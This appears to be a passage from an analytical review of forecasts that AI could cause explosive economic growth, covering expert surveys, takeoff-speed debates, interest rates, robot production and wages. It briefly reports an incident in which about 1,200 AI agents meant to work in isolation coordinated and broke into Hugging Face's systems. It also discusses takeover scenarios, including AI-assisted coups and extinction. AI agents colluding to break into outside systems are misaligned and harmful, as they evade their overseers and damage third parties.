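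If AGI were certain to arrive, the probability of explosive growth this century would rise only from 40% to 50%. If AGI were certain to bring explosive growth, the probability would rise to 80%. With these figures, new evidence about AI can barely bring the median date into this century, whereas new evidence about economics could bring it forward by decades.

To turn this into dates, suppose that explosive growth either begins ten years after AGI or does not begin this century. The dates below use the panel's converted figures for AGI, which rise from a 20% chance by 2039 to an 80% chance by 2099.

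| Chance that AGI leads to explosive growth | Median date for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2072 |
| 80% | 2079 |
| 70% | 2094 |
| 50% | none this century |

If every AGI date were ten years earlier and the chance that AGI never arrives stayed at 20%, the first three medians would also be ten years earlier, and the last row would not change. Someone at 70% and someone at 50% hold fairly similar views, but the first would forecast 2094 and the second would forecast no date this century.

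### What economists and AI experts forecast

Those calculations combine different people's beliefs. Karger and colleagues asked the same people about both AI and the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The questionnaire, which took eight hours on average, described three levels of AI that might exist by the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI could use it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

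| Scenario | Software and research | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert a day, and reviews literature like a capable PhD student | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | AI does almost all five-day programming jobs, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Do the dishes as fast as people; robotaxis drive anywhere people can | 47.4% |
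| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance programmers and cuts years of research to months or days | Help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

Participants then forecast American economic growth, first based on their overall view of the future and then assuming each scenario came true. In the next table, "2030" means average yearly growth over 2025–2029 and "2050" means the average over 2045–2049. Growth from 2021 to 2025 averaged 2.4%.

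| Median forecast of yearly growth | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even in the rapid scenario, no group's median comes close to 30%. The AI experts are the most divided. A quarter of them forecast growth of at least 10% in the late 2040s if progress is rapid, but three quarters see at most a one-in-ten chance that it will exceed about 16%. That chance is far below Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds, although theirs cover the whole world and run to 2100.

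The economists' explanations mostly concerned what happens after the AI exists. They mentioned adoption lags, shortages of chips and power, an ageing population and trade wars. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. People whose growth forecasts for 2030 were in the top fifth expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all these obstacles.

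The economists also forecast slow adoption. In the rapid scenario, they expected generative AI to assist with 24% of American working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. Americans would still be doing more than a third of their work without it twenty years after AI surpassed people at most tasks.

Economists and AI experts gave moderate or rapid AI progress nearly the same combined chance, 61% and 62% respectively, but their growth forecasts for each scenario were much further apart. For 2050, the economists' median forecasts were 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.5% in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and the AI experts' were 2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3%. Weighting the economists' forecasts by their own probabilities gives 2.6% growth. Using the AI experts' forecasts with the economists' probabilities raises that to 3.6%.

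### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, and Karger and colleagues quote his claim that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve, and much less about its present effects, how fast it would be adopted or how well it could replace people.

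Published growth models give this claim some support. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts and their assumptions. The forecasts from Acemoglu, Goldman Sachs, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and Epoch AI's GATE model are all higher when AI takes over more work.

| Forecast | Work that AI takes over | Effect on yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks within ten years | adds 0.07 points |
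| Goldman Sachs | Tasks of up to medium difficulty, no outdoor or physical jobs | adds 1.5 points |
| Korinek and Suh | All tasks within 20 years | raises it to about 18% |
| GATE | Most tasks within 20 years | raises it to about 30% by 2035 |

Several of the low forecasts are not fully independent, because they share an assumption. Acemoglu, an International Monetary Fund study of Europe and the Penn Wharton Budget Model all assume that firms will find it profitable to automate only 23% of the tasks that AI could affect. Ege Erdil, who led the work on GATE, one of the high forecasts, does not himself expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years, citing his own later dates and his doubts about the model.

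AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also lists which jobs AI can automate as the first of three questions that separate Acemoglu from Korinek. But the models in the table differ in their assumptions about economics as well as about AI. Acemoglu adds up cost savings on existing work, while Korinek and Suh let machines replace scarce labour throughout the economy. People who assume the same AI capabilities can still disagree about their effect on growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu debate whether AI that can do most cognitive work would cause a radical break in growth.

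### Splitting the variance

Karger and colleagues measured the two kinds of disagreement by splitting up the variance of the growth forecasts, a measure of their total spread. Each participant had given a central forecast and an 80% range, both overall and for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of answers. They then worked out what each person's answers implied about the other two scenarios combined, and pooled everyone's curves.

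The pooled spread has four sources. Individual economists may be unsure how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario, and they may disagree with each other about it. They may also be unsure which scenario will happen, and disagree about that. If Cunningham were right about these economists, they should disagree much more about which scenario will happen than about growth within a scenario.

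An appendix to the paper gives an invented example, which is very different from the survey's real answers. Forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance, and expects growth of 8% in that scenario and 2% otherwise. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance, and expects growth of 6% and 2.4%. Both are fairly sure how much growth each scenario would bring, so almost all of the spread in the growth forecasts comes from not knowing which scenario will happen.

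| Share of the variance in growth forecasts | Invented example | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Disagreement about which scenario | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

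The economists' disagreement about growth within a given scenario was more than fifty times as large as their disagreement about which scenario would happen. In forecasts of how many people will be in the labour force in 2050, the first kind of disagreement accounts for 39.7% of the variance and the second for 0.2%. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. However, by far the largest part of the spread is each person's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

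Their conclusion holds for the people they asked, but the 0.3% needs careful reading. Disagreement about which scenario will happen can change growth forecasts only to the extent that expected growth differs between scenarios. The economists' figures for 2030 imply that rapid progress would raise growth by about one percentage point, and that the probabilities they give it typically differ from the average by about eight percentage points. This disagreement therefore typically moves their growth forecasts by about 0.08 percentage points (8% of one point). Disagreement about growth within each scenario comes to about 0.6 percentage points.

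Suppose the same economists had accepted Korinek and Suh's 18% growth for the rapid scenario. The scenario would then raise growth by about 15 points, and the same spread in probabilities would produce 1.2 points of disagreement, twice the 0.6. Cunningham's claim can therefore be right about people who accept the models of explosive growth but wrong about economists in general, most of whom reject them. Whether to accept those models is itself a disagreement about economics, and most arguments between the two camps stem from it.

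### How far to trust the survey

The samples are small. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 (about 3%) completed the survey, and Karger and colleagues then removed those who did not meet their criteria. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. The economists who answered were also younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the growth forecasts. The AI experts' 5.3% is less reliable because it is the median of 47 widely scattered answers, and a different sample could easily have moved it by a percentage point or two.

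Some answers were also inconsistent. For example, someone might give the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expect 8% growth in it, but also say that overall growth will almost certainly be between 3% and 5%. Karger and colleagues left such answers out of the variance calculation. They write that these were 11–21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, but the table in their appendix shows about 6–16%. For the public's growth forecasts, the proportion was around 40%.

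Dropping these answers probably biases the result. People are most likely to fail the check if they give the rapid scenario a high probability and expect it to change growth a lot, and the choice of scenario matters most for these people. The calculation also caps growth at 10% so that a few extreme answers do not dominate. Some experts forecast growth well above 10%, and the cap treats 12% and 30% as the same, so the method is poorly suited to measuring disagreement about explosive growth.

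Another problem is that the calculation treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one. If two economists disagree only about which of the two will happen, it counts that as a disagreement about economics. This seems to matter little for growth, because the economists' forecasts for the two scenarios in 2030 are only 0.6 points apart, so correcting for it would lower the 16.1% by perhaps two points.

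It is harder to know whether participants accepted the rapid scenario as written. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have kept their forecasts too close to past growth, which the survey displayed prominently beside the questions. They also found that participants who departed from the scenarios most often assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robots. Because these departures were similar, the researchers doubt that they explain much of the disagreement, though a shared departure can still lower everyone's forecast.

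The economists' forecasts are much closer to what would be expected in a world without robots than in the scenario they read. Growth at their rapid rates would make the American economy about 40% larger in 2050 than growth at their slow rates. Jones and Tonetti's model gives an increase of about 48% if AI does all cognitive work and the office workers move to physical jobs. An economist who ignored the robots in the scenario could therefore forecast 3.5% growth without expecting especially slow adoption, while one who included them would have to expect long delays or severe bottlenecks.

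Cunningham's change of view suggests how easily an economist can avoid the question. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from April 2026, Cunningham (2026) writes that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would follow if computers could do everything people do. He now thinks "things would go bananas". His experience is weak evidence about 69 others, some of whom surely did consider the scenario and concluded that institutions would hold growth back.

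A repeat of the main questions gives better evidence that beliefs about AI have little effect on economists' growth forecasts. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of the survey to its standing panel. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, double the 10% in the original survey, but forecast the same 2.5% growth for 2030 and only half a point more for 2050 (3.0% instead of 2.5%). The two samples contained different people, so other differences between them may also have affected the forecasts.

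### What could separate the forecasts by 2030

Growth figures for the next few years will do little to show which forecast is right, because the early and late forecasters at the start of this section both expect ordinary growth until at least 2032. The surveyed economists' 80% ranges for average growth in 2025–2029 also largely overlap. They are 1.0–4.0% overall and 1.2–5.5% with rapid progress, so 3% growth would be consistent with either.

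Adoption should give an earlier signal. Generative AI assisted with an estimated 3.35% of working hours in 2024. The economists expected that share to reach 8% in 2030 in the slow scenario, 13% in the moderate one and 24% in the rapid one. A sevenfold rise to near 24% would be evidence against a delay of several decades in office work, though AI may do very little of the work in an assisted hour.

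Different assumptions about robot production could make the two forecasts diverge almost as quickly. Factories that start at a million general-purpose robots a year would make 32 million a year after five years if production doubled annually, but fewer than four million if it grew by 30% a year. Slow production would push the early forecast into the 2050s even if the AI arrived in 2032 as expected. Fast production would bring the late forecast forward by only 14 years, because courts, regulators and firms would still have to reorganise after the robots were ready.

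## The pace of change before and after a break in growth

Takeoff speed is how quickly economic growth rises from roughly normal to its fastest rate once AI begins to drive it. Two forecasters who both expect explosive growth in 2045 can still disagree about whether economic statistics would already look unusual in 2042.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In his 2018 blog post *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be much faster than recent growth, since world output took 19 years to double after 2000.

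AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same ratio to estimates of past world output. It found one clear exception, when output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having doubled over any earlier 4,000-year period. A second exception probably came between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. Both are doubtful because all output figures for such early periods involve guesswork. Every later acceleration, including the Industrial Revolution, was slow by this standard.

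The hyperbolic curves fitted to the historical record also pass this test. If the exponent B is 1, output doubles each time the remaining time to the blow-up date halves. It therefore doubles between eight and four years before that date, and the first one-year doubling starts two years before it. The curve passes for any B below 2, and the estimates from the historical record were all 1.22 or lower. A fast takeoff would require a sharper acceleration than these curves show.

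AI could produce such a break if its output grew quickly from a small base. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If total output is the sum of the two, AI's growth is hard to see in the total until the two parts are nearly equal. The table assumes that the non-AI part grows by 3% a year.

| AI output each year is multiplied by | Rise in total output in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Christiano's test |
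|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2-fold | Slow |
| 4 | 1.7-fold | Fast |
| 10 | 1.3-fold | Fast |

In the first row, total growth in successive years is roughly 6%, 10%, 23%, 52% and 100%. That counts as a slow takeoff, but anyone who waited for 20% growth before taking the idea seriously would have about two years before output was doubling annually.

In a comment on the post, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, though most of that was for cases close to the boundary. He thinks the additive model exaggerates how sudden the takeoff would be, because people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that AI's weakness at long tasks would by itself make the takeoff clearly slow. Someone in the same discussion replied that this effect is small enough to ignore.

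The evidence on weak links supports Christiano's view as long as some essential tasks need people. AI that is excellent at half of all tasks then makes people more valuable at the other half, and output starts to rise well before full automation. Once machines can do everything, the additive model fits better.

### Ordinary growth until a sudden end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, expects no economic warning. In a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Christiano described a fast takeoff as one in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky instead expects growth to stay at about 5% until an AI kills everyone within seconds, so 3,000% growth would never appear in any statistics.

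Christiano argues that takeoff will be gradual because developers will build a slightly worse AI before they build an incredibly intelligent one, and the slightly worse one would already transform the world. Yudkowsky agrees that the weaker AI will come first but denies that it would transform the world. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the planet. He adds that the first AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, was a clear precursor of AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods.

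Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every model useful, so progress in usefulness should be steadier in AI. Yudkowsky replies that evolution did not select humans for nuclear engineering either, yet they became good at it, so a small change in design can evidently bring ability in many fields at once.

He also thinks that regulation would keep weaker AI from having much effect on output figures. He says that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would hardly help. Only an AI powerful enough to get round the bureaucracy would have a large effect, and by then output figures would no longer matter.

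Events since 2021 partly support both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Firms pay for AI systems that are far from superhuman, and those systems have improved through many intermediate versions, as Christiano expected. National productivity figures have hardly moved, which fits Yudkowsky's view of deployment. But slow adoption alone is not evidence for or against a sudden jump in ability later.

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, could come years before or after growth speeds up. The two events may require different abilities. An AI that costs $10,000 an hour to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but one copy advising a political faction might be worth the price. Speeding up the world economy also requires designing products, building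 factories and displacing established firms, which can take longer than a coup or a war.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on its old trend, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying much on the analogy, but it does show that a lasting shift of power can come before faster growth. That is enough to support his conclusion that output is a noisy signal.

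Chan and colleagues describe a recent incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated with one another and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The incident was far from a point of no return, but even a much larger one like it would not show up in growth figures.

### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

The most detailed model of the approach to a break in growth measures what AI can do rather than economic output. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. AI could "readily" automate a task if using it would be profitable, organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they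 gave it priority, and there were enough computers to replace everyone doing the work.

Davidson first estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train AI for all cognitive tasks than for 20% of them. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he considers anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

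Davidson then estimates the speed from the three trends Cotra used: budgets, chip prices and algorithms. If effective compute grows about threefold a year on average, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes eight years. A fuller model of research and investment lengthens that to about 12 years, because it includes more obstacles. Letting AI do a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms shortens it to five. When he varies all uncertain inputs together, the median falls to about three years, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work.

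| Probability that the gap takes no longer than this | Model | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

The figures assume that full automation of cognitive work arrives by 2100. Davidson's own range is wider because the model leaves out sudden jumps in ability and delays in deploying AI. In *what a compute centric framework says about ai takeoff*, a forum version of the argument, he puts the chance of a takeoff in under three months at about 10%, but calls that figure especially fragile. He also expects AI to go from matching professionals at all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them in less than a year.

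In the model, an early date and a fast takeoff tend to go together. If AGI needs little computation, the gap is small, and developers can cross much of it just by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run. If AGI needs a lot of computation, they will already be using a large share when they reach the 20% mark, so they will have to wait for better chips and algorithms.

Even if AI companies take three years to get from the first of these milestones to the second, the rise in growth could look almost instantaneous in national accounts, because other firms need time to adopt the technology. Davidson estimates that AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, or roughly a tenth, if everyone used it wherever it was profitable. If firms adopted it at a steady pace over ten years, it would add only about 3% to output in the first three. Annual growth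 would then be around 4% instead of 3% when AI became able to do all cognitive work.

### Signs that economists have looked for

Nordhaus tried to identify changes that should appear in economic data as a singularity approaches. His theory requires information to replace other things easily. If consumers make this substitution, average growth rises as their spending shifts towards fast-improving products, but growth can rise without limit only if firms make it in production. Nordhaus examined American spending on 89 categories of goods and services from 1929 to 2012 and found that spending tended to shift away from the categories that were getting cheaper fastest.

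The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises his six other tests, from the article he published in 2021.

| What should happen near a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising about 0.5% a year, so this is roughly a century away |
| Capital gets very cheap | Apart from computers, its price was falling fairly slowly |
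| The stock of capital grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking |
| Information technology dominates the capital stock | Its share was rising, but dominance is more than a century away |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that four of the six indicators were moving in the wrong direction altogether.

The century-long wait implied by the other two indicators depends on information capital remaining as hard to substitute for labour as Nordhaus's model assumes. In a typical simulation, the number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. If we ignore the accumulation of new machines, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises by about 2% a year. At that rate, capital's share of income takes about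 145 years to rise from a third to 90%. With an elasticity of 2, it takes 58 years.

AI could change that elasticity abruptly, because a machine that can do a worker's whole job is a much closer substitute for the worker than one that only helps. A commenter on the forum post notes that Nordhaus used only a few decades of data and a model with strong assumptions. The tests would probably detect a singularity that developed gradually over fifty years. In the additive example above, however, AI accounts for less than 0.5% of output five years before the first annual doubling, and none of the six indicators would detect it.

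### What interest rates imply

Financial markets might give an earlier signal because investors act on what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that anyone who expects to be much richer in 2050 has little reason to save for then. People would want to borrow and spend now, and lenders could demand higher real (after-inflation) interest rates. Fear of extinction should have the same effect, since people who don't expect to be alive have no use for savings.

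If investors saw a 50% chance that money would stop mattering within thirty years, because of extreme abundance or extinction, they would want about 2.3 percentage points more interest each year on a thirty-year bond. Inflation-protected thirty-year US bonds paid about 2.5% in 2025, and ordinary impatience and growth can account for most or all of that. Chow and colleagues had earlier pointed to low real rates on 30- to 50-year loans and offered two explanations: transformative AI is unlikely for decades, or markets are badly wrong.

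A third possibility is that investors expect fast growth but are unsure of their own share in it. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to an investor whenever her spending doubles. If she is certain that her spending will rise 5.25-fold in thirty years, she will save only if the real interest rate is at least about 5.7% a year, even if she is perfectly patient. Suppose instead that her spending has an even chance of rising tenfold or of falling by half because a machine takes her job. The average is still 5.25-fold, but she would accept a rate slightly below zero because savings would be so valuable if she lost her job. Low rates are therefore compatible with a widespread belief in explosive growth if many people also fear being left out of it.

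Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can affect some goods much more than others. If people expect AI to make software and entertainment almost free but leave houses as scarce as ever, they may see little reason to save less for a house.

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied changes in interest rates instead of their level. It tracked American government bond yields around 15 major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still lower 15 trading days later. Yields on inflation-protected and corporate bonds moved similarly.

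In their model, a typical release lowered the perceived yearly chance of extreme abundance or extinction by about 0.13 percentage points, or else lowered expected growth. Researchers cannot use bond prices to tell abundance from extinction, because money loses its value in both. The result conflicts with the view that investors were gradually coming to expect explosive growth, since a typical release seems to have made them expect less of it.

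Other news may explain much of the fall. Three of the releases came between 3 November and 6 December 2023, when bond yields were dropping quickly because investors expected central banks to cut rates. Andrews and Farboodi compare the release dates with other dates to allow for such coincidences. But their significance test relies on release dates being effectively random, and 15 partly overlapping events are a small sample. Their data also end before the systems of 2025 and 2026 were released.

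### Investment and revenue

Investment is a more optimistic sign for growth than interest rates are. Chan and colleagues report that the leading AI companies are investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. But investors need not expect 30% growth to spend this much. Andrews and Farboodi note that AI companies could become highly profitable by doing workers' jobs slightly more cheaply, which would barely affect growth.

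Heavy spending also raises measured output before AI has made anything else more productive, because a new data centre counts as output in the year it is built. A rise in growth during a construction boom is therefore weak evidence of a takeoff. If the new computers did valuable work, growth would stay high after construction levelled off.

Revenue is closer to the value of the work AI does. Christiano thinks the most important question about takeoff speed is how large AI revenue becomes before AI is transformative. He considers a slow takeoff very likely if revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars, but if it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer depends on how one values speculative investment in AI. For example, sales of $100 billion a year that tripled annually would reach $2.7 trillion after three years and $24 trillion after five. On that path, AI would first become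 a visible part of the world economy in the fourth year.

Company revenue can overstate or understate AI's economic effect. Some of it is the same money counted several times, as when a software firm pays a model developer, which pays a cloud company. But a firm that pays $1,000 for AI and saves $20,000 in wages adds only $1,000 to AI revenue. Revenue also leaves out AI that a developer uses in its own research, where the software feedback loop would begin.

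### Robots that build robots

Once machines can do nearly all work, the growth rate depends on how quickly they can make more machines. Extending Hanson's series of growth modes by one step gives an economy that doubles every week or two, but this extrapolates from two earlier transitions and does not explain how anyone would build things that fast.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) describes how AI and robots could speed up physical production. At first AI directs human workers, which Hadshar and Davidson think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. They estimate that this system could double about once a year with today's physical technology. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

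The tenfold rise in the first stage looks high. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating all cognitive work and moving office workers into physical jobs raises output by only 48–100%. For output to rise tenfold, AI would also have to make each manual worker at least five times as productive through better instructions, tools and organisation.

The yearly doubling is easier to check. The world's buildings and equipment are worth roughly three years of output, so a dollar of capital produces about 33 cents a year. The table assumes that 5% of capital wears out annually and that worker shortages no longer limit production.

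| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Share reinvested | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.33 (about today's figures) | 25% | 3% | 21 years |
| $0.33 | 100% | 28% | 2.8 years |
| $0.67 | 50% | 28% | 2.8 years |
| $0.67 | 100% | 62% | 1.4 years |
| $1.00 | 100% | 95% | 1 year |

Doubling every year therefore requires capital about three times as productive as today's and an economy that reinvests almost all its output. Some of the extra productivity could come from longer hours, since a robot can work most of a 168-hour week, while a factory with one daily shift runs for about 40. But oil refineries and chip factories already run day and night, so they would gain little. The economy could reach this level of reinvestment without people cutting their consumption. If consumption stayed at today's level while output doubled three times, it would fall from about three quarters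 of output to less than a tenth.

### Limits on the fast period

Construction time limits this kind of growth even if robots are extremely productive, because a half-built factory makes nothing. Suppose each finished factory makes the equipment for one or ten new factories a year.

| Time to build a factory | Doubling time, one new factory a year | Doubling time, ten new factories a year |
|---|---|---|
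| 1 year | 15 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 20 months | 8 months |
| 5 years | 31 months | 15 months |

Making factories ten times as productive speeds up growth by much less than ten times. In Hanson's extrapolation, output doubles every two weeks, so machines would have to finish whole new factories within weeks. Manufacturing and construction cycles for computer hardware take years today, according to Chan and colleagues.

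Specialised parts and materials would probably limit robot production before raw materials did, because each has its own supply chain and the slowest one delays the rest. A billion robots weighing 70 kilograms each would weigh 70 million tonnes, about 4% of the steel the world makes in a year. Steel would become scarce only after the number of robots had doubled about five more times.

Energy sets a firmer limit. The world uses roughly 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would match that sunlight after 12 or 13 doublings. That would take 33 years at 30% annual growth, about 12 years if output doubled every year, and six months if it doubled every two weeks. Heat would become a problem well before then. For example, using 1,200 terawatts from nuclear fusion would warm the planet nearly as strongly as human activity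 has so far. Solar panels would add much less heat, because the ground beneath them would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

An economy can also grow by getting more value from each unit of energy. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, doubt that this would protect the environment during explosive growth. When a factory becomes more efficient, they argue, people usually produce and consume more instead of using fewer resources. They expect growth in output to outweigh any gain in efficiency and recommend legal caps on resource use. If output grew by 30% a year and energy efficiency improved by an extraordinarily fast 13% a year, energy use would still double roughly every five years.

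Experiments also take time. Even the most intelligent researcher would need at least five years to measure the five-year survival rate of a new cancer treatment. If thinking takes nine months of a year-long project and the experiment takes three, instant thinking would make the project only four times as fast. Researchers with vast amounts of AI labour could run more experiments at once, choose better ones and replace some with simulations, but nobody knows how much this would speed up research.

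This uncertainty is behind much of the disagreement about takeoff. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robots. Suppose AI automates all the intellectual work in those fields in 2028. On the fast view she describes, little changes physically for some months while AI improves itself, and then it invents in days, weeks or months what would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI's self-improvement also depends on automating mines, factories and power stations, so the same transformation takes years. Sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly. The evidence on experiments and construction makes the fast view hard to accept, because it would require almost every physical delay to shrink by a factor of hundreds.

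Public opposition could also slow growth. A robot economy that doubled every year would need twice as much land, power lines, mines and permission to build each year. Residents already delay single wind farms for years. Opposition would slow growth worldwide only if it were widespread, because a country that welcomed robot factories would soon produce more than all the countries that refused them. But the first few doublings would have to happen in places where residents or governments could block them.

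Within these limits, growth could still change almost everything in a period that is very short by historical standards. If output doubled every year, it would rise about a thousandfold in a decade. Growth must then slow, even if the economy expands into space. A civilisation spreading in all directions at close to the speed of light would gain volume with the cube of time, which means growth of about 3% a year after a hundred years and 0.3% after a thousand.

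### What GDP would record

National accounts could badly misstate the pace of change, because total output depends on the prices used to add different things together. For example, an economy might spend $50 on software and $50 on housing before AI makes software a thousand times as plentiful and leaves the amount of housing unchanged. At the old prices, output rises about 500-fold. But if software becomes so cheap that people spend only 10% of their money on it and the rest on housing, output rises by only 11% at the new prices.

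Both figures are valid. The first uses the new software's value to someone who still finds it scarce, and the second uses its value to someone who already has more than enough. Statisticians usually update prices every year and chain the results, which gives a figure between the two that depends on the order in which prices fell. Christiano therefore expects some reasonable measures of output to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending mainly on how they value AI's research compared with other mental work.

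Official growth figures could also overstate what people gain. If robots spent a decade making factories that made more robots, GDP might double every year while households ate the same food and lived in the same houses. Interest rates would then be a poor guide too, because the argument for high rates depends on people expecting to consume more, and consumption would grow far more slowly than output.

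## Jobs, wages and taxes during a sharp transition

Most households live on wages, so what they gain from a sudden acceleration in growth depends on their jobs and pay. Both can get worse even as national output rises sharply. The speed of automation matters as much as its extent.

Careers last about forty years, so roughly 2.5% of workers retire each year. Suppose machines take over every job in occupations that employ half the workforce. If this takes 60 years, those occupations lose about 1.7% of their original jobs a year, and retirements alone would more than cover the loss for the first forty years. If it takes six years, only 15% of the workers in those occupations would retire in that time. The other 85%, more than 40% of the whole workforce, would need a new occupation in mid-career within those six years. A student who began a four-year degree for one of these jobs at the start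 of the transition would get two years of work in it.

In normal times, people move between occupations slowly. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses American data from 2010–19 on "cognitive" workers, meaning those in management, professional, sales and office jobs. About 0.84% of them became unemployed each month, and 19% of those who found new work found it outside these occupations. Roughly 2% a year therefore left cognitive work by this route, and people moving into cognitive work replaced most of them.

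### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens to wages as machines take over more tasks. In their model, tasks differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them, and machines can do tasks up to a limit that rises exponentially. People can do any task, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

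Automation raises wages by making the economy richer, which increases the value of the work people still do, but it also lowers them by crowding displaced workers into that work. Building more machines helps workers because it makes labour scarcer relative to capital. If automation gets too far ahead of investment, labour stops being scarce and the wage falls to what one unit of capital earns. This can happen even while some tasks still need people.

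The published starting values allow a rough calculation. Machines do 61% of tasks at the start, and workers receive 66% of income.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if firms add no capital (start = 100) | Capital needed to keep the wage at 100 (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 1 |
| 70% | 83 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 44 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 36 | 3.5 |
| 95% | 36 | 7.2 |

Without new capital, wages reach their lowest point when machines can do 82% of tasks. Wages are then 64% lower than at the start, and output is 31% higher.

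Korinek and Suh simulate two cases in which machines eventually do every task, one taking 20 years and the other 5. In the 20-year case, machines take over about two percentage points more of all tasks each year. Without any investment, wages would reach their floor after 11 years. Firms have time to invest, so wages instead grow slightly at first and collapse later, but still before automation is complete. In the 5-year case, machines take over nearly eight points a year and wages collapse after about three years. They would reach their floor after 2.7 years without any investment, so investment barely delays the collapse.

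Both cases end with output growing by 18% a year, wages at the floor, and labour's share of income halving about every four years. A slower transition gives workers and governments more time to prepare, but wages still fall if machines can eventually do every task.

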